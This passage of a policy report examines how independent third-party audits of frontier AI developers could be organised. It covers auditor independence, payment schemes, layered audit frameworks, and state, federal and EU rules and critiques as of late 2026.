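A firm would need at least 10 clients under a 10% limit and 7 under a 15% limit, which would be difficult if it audited only frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

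A ban on consulting is easier to write, but it conflicts with how developers use outside experts. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists extra capacity for a developer's own testing as one purpose of outside assessment. This work may be useful, but a firm that designed a developer's tests should not later audit them. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members do so if they disclosed it.

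Payment from a common pool could be easier to carry over to AI. Developers could pay a levy into a fund run by a regulator or an independent body, or insurers, who lose money when they underestimate a risk, could hire the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for progress on these alternatives by the end of 2026 but do not choose between them. Their scheme bars companies from paying their own auditors only at AAL-3 and above, so a company could still pay its auditor at the two lower levels, which they want developers to adopt first.

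### Three layers and outsider oversight

Two earlier frameworks address matters that the 2026 proposal largely leaves aside. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, extend auditing to products built on a model, and divide the work into three layers:

- A governance audit examines the provider's procedures, records and division of responsibility. Auditors need access to premises, documents and staff. Management gets the full report, which usually stays private.
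- A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before release, for qualities such as robustness, truthfulness and resistance to leaking training data. Auditors need the model's parameters and training data, and companies that build on the model can use the results.
- An application audit checks whether a product's purpose is lawful and how it affects people, both before and after launch. Black-box access is usually enough, and the public should get at least a summary.

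Results from each layer inform the others. An application auditor can check whether a product accounts for weaknesses found in the model audit, and logs from the product can help the provider improve the next model. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for providers and use application audits more selectively. They do not settle who should carry out the audits or what should happen afterwards.

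Raji and colleagues focus on those two questions. They compared 13 American audit systems, covering subjects such as nursing homes, children's products and clinical trials. In all 13, auditors could see information that outsiders could not. In nine, the audited party chose and paid the auditor, and only two required auditors to rotate. The researchers warn that if a company also controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and little happens after the report, an outside audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company checking itself.

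The proposal includes a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, an oversight board for auditors, and a registry of audit results that the public or approved users could search. Journalists, law firms and public interest groups could qualify as auditors, as could academics and commercial firms. Reports of harm would help regulators decide what to audit, but some groups report problems less often than others. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets.

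The frameworks differ on how closely auditors should work with developers. Mökander and colleagues want external auditors to collaborate with providers, who know their systems best. Raji and colleagues describe an audit of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. Auditors need a company's help to understand its records, but they can accept it without letting the company decide what they investigate.

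### The three layers applied to a manuscript editor

Consider a tool that corrects scientific manuscripts by sending them to another company's model. The three layers would divide its audit like this:

| Layer | Who or what the auditor examines | Example questions | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider | Does it warn customers before changing the model? Does it train on their manuscripts? | Policies, records and staff |
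| Model | The provider's model | Does it strengthen claims when asked only to correct grammar? Can users extract unpublished text from it? | Parameters and training data |
| Application | The editing tool | Does it delete citations or reject papers on women's health? Can authors see every change? | Inputs and outputs |

August and colleagues' comparison of editors amounted to a small application audit. It found deleted citations but could not show whether the model or the surrounding product had removed them. A model auditor could submit the same paragraphs directly to the model, without the product's instructions and filters. If the citations still disappeared, the model's provider would have a problem to fix; otherwise, the auditor would examine the editing tool next.

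The governance layer largely leaves out the companies that sell the tools. Mökander and colleagues considered auditing the management of these companies but thought it impractical because there are so many. Yet these companies choose the model, write the instructions and decide when to switch suppliers. The toolkit in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) could help auditors assess them. It includes interview questions for everyone responsible for designing, developing or deploying a system, and a rubric that rates both the process and the results.

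Under the 2026 proposal, auditors would examine only the provider, and they probably would not check for false or missing citations. When Brundage and colleagues compared their risk categories with 300 recent AI incidents, they set aside cases without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. For a researcher using the editing tool, a false or missing citation may be the most important failure to check for.

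### State, federal and European rules in late 2026

Illinois has adopted the closest equivalent to the proposal. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the state's new law, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to arrange an independent audit every year. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for retaining and publishing the results. Developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on new models before deploying them. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording.

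California's new laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire them. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, so legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

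Federal audit rules remain proposals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers bills, executive actions and industry plans, and its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, describes several competing designs. Some proposals would require audits of particular uses of AI, and others would have private bodies certify models. Others would create a single testing organisation, require government approval before release, or place outsiders inside AI companies. The design would largely determine who picks the auditor. A developer could choose among private certifiers, but would not have that choice if a government body did the testing.

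In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must obtain independent external evaluations, including after release, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Developers find the assessors themselves, and the code calls for adequate access to the model. Much of the information from these evaluations goes to regulators rather than the public. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

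The Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate these models itself or appoint experts to do so, and request access to source code. In an undated position statement, the think tank interface urges the office to accredit independent assessors, and asks the office and member states to fund enough of them. The Act treats hiring tools separately, as high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it lets the providers of these tools assess their own compliance in most cases.

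The White House and several large AI companies announced an accord on September 29, 2026. Under it, developers are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to test those controls. An independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings and the response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai also reports that the accord sets no minimum level of access and does not require the results to be published.

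Most of these rules concern severe or catastrophic harm. Brundage and colleagues compared their four risk categories with the EU code and with two earlier state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social effects. The state laws fully cover only information security and leave out social effects. None of the four categories specifically covers bias or how well a tool works, so a developer could pass such an audit with a model that favours some job applicants because of their names.

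One argument for this priority is that outsiders can measure many biases by comparing outputs, as the hiring audits did, but need compulsory access to inspect a company's security or its unreleased models. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

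### The critics and the replies

Critics say that developers and lawmakers are relying on a profession that barely exists. Krywko reports that no standard defines a rigorous AI audit, and Desai warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The accord does leave this gap, but the proposed remedy needs close examination because Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms.

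Supporters reply that standards can develop through practice. Desai points to a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the certification company AIUC. It combines an established review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Both organisations have an interest in its success. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that detailed standards can encourage auditors to follow a checklist instead of using their judgement.

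Qualified auditors are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They propose training academics, combining specialists from several firms and automating routine checks. They accept that requiring more audits than the profession can handle would encourage auditors to be less thorough. Raji and colleagues prefer professional accreditation to state licences, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services and has an uncertain effect on their quality.

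The dispute over captured auditors intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects evaluators to find it hard to criticise staff with whom they share an office and Friday drinks. But he also says that auditors need access to people above all, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

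Auditors who do not need a developer's goodwill can resist that pressure more easily. In a discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter from Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the organisation's existence. Such a group is freer to publish criticism, but if it lost those relationships it would see less of what happens inside the companies.

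Amodei's plan would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence what companies remove. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair and send disputes over redactions to arbitration. METR has already tried part of this approach. It read the full text of a safety document and stated publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.
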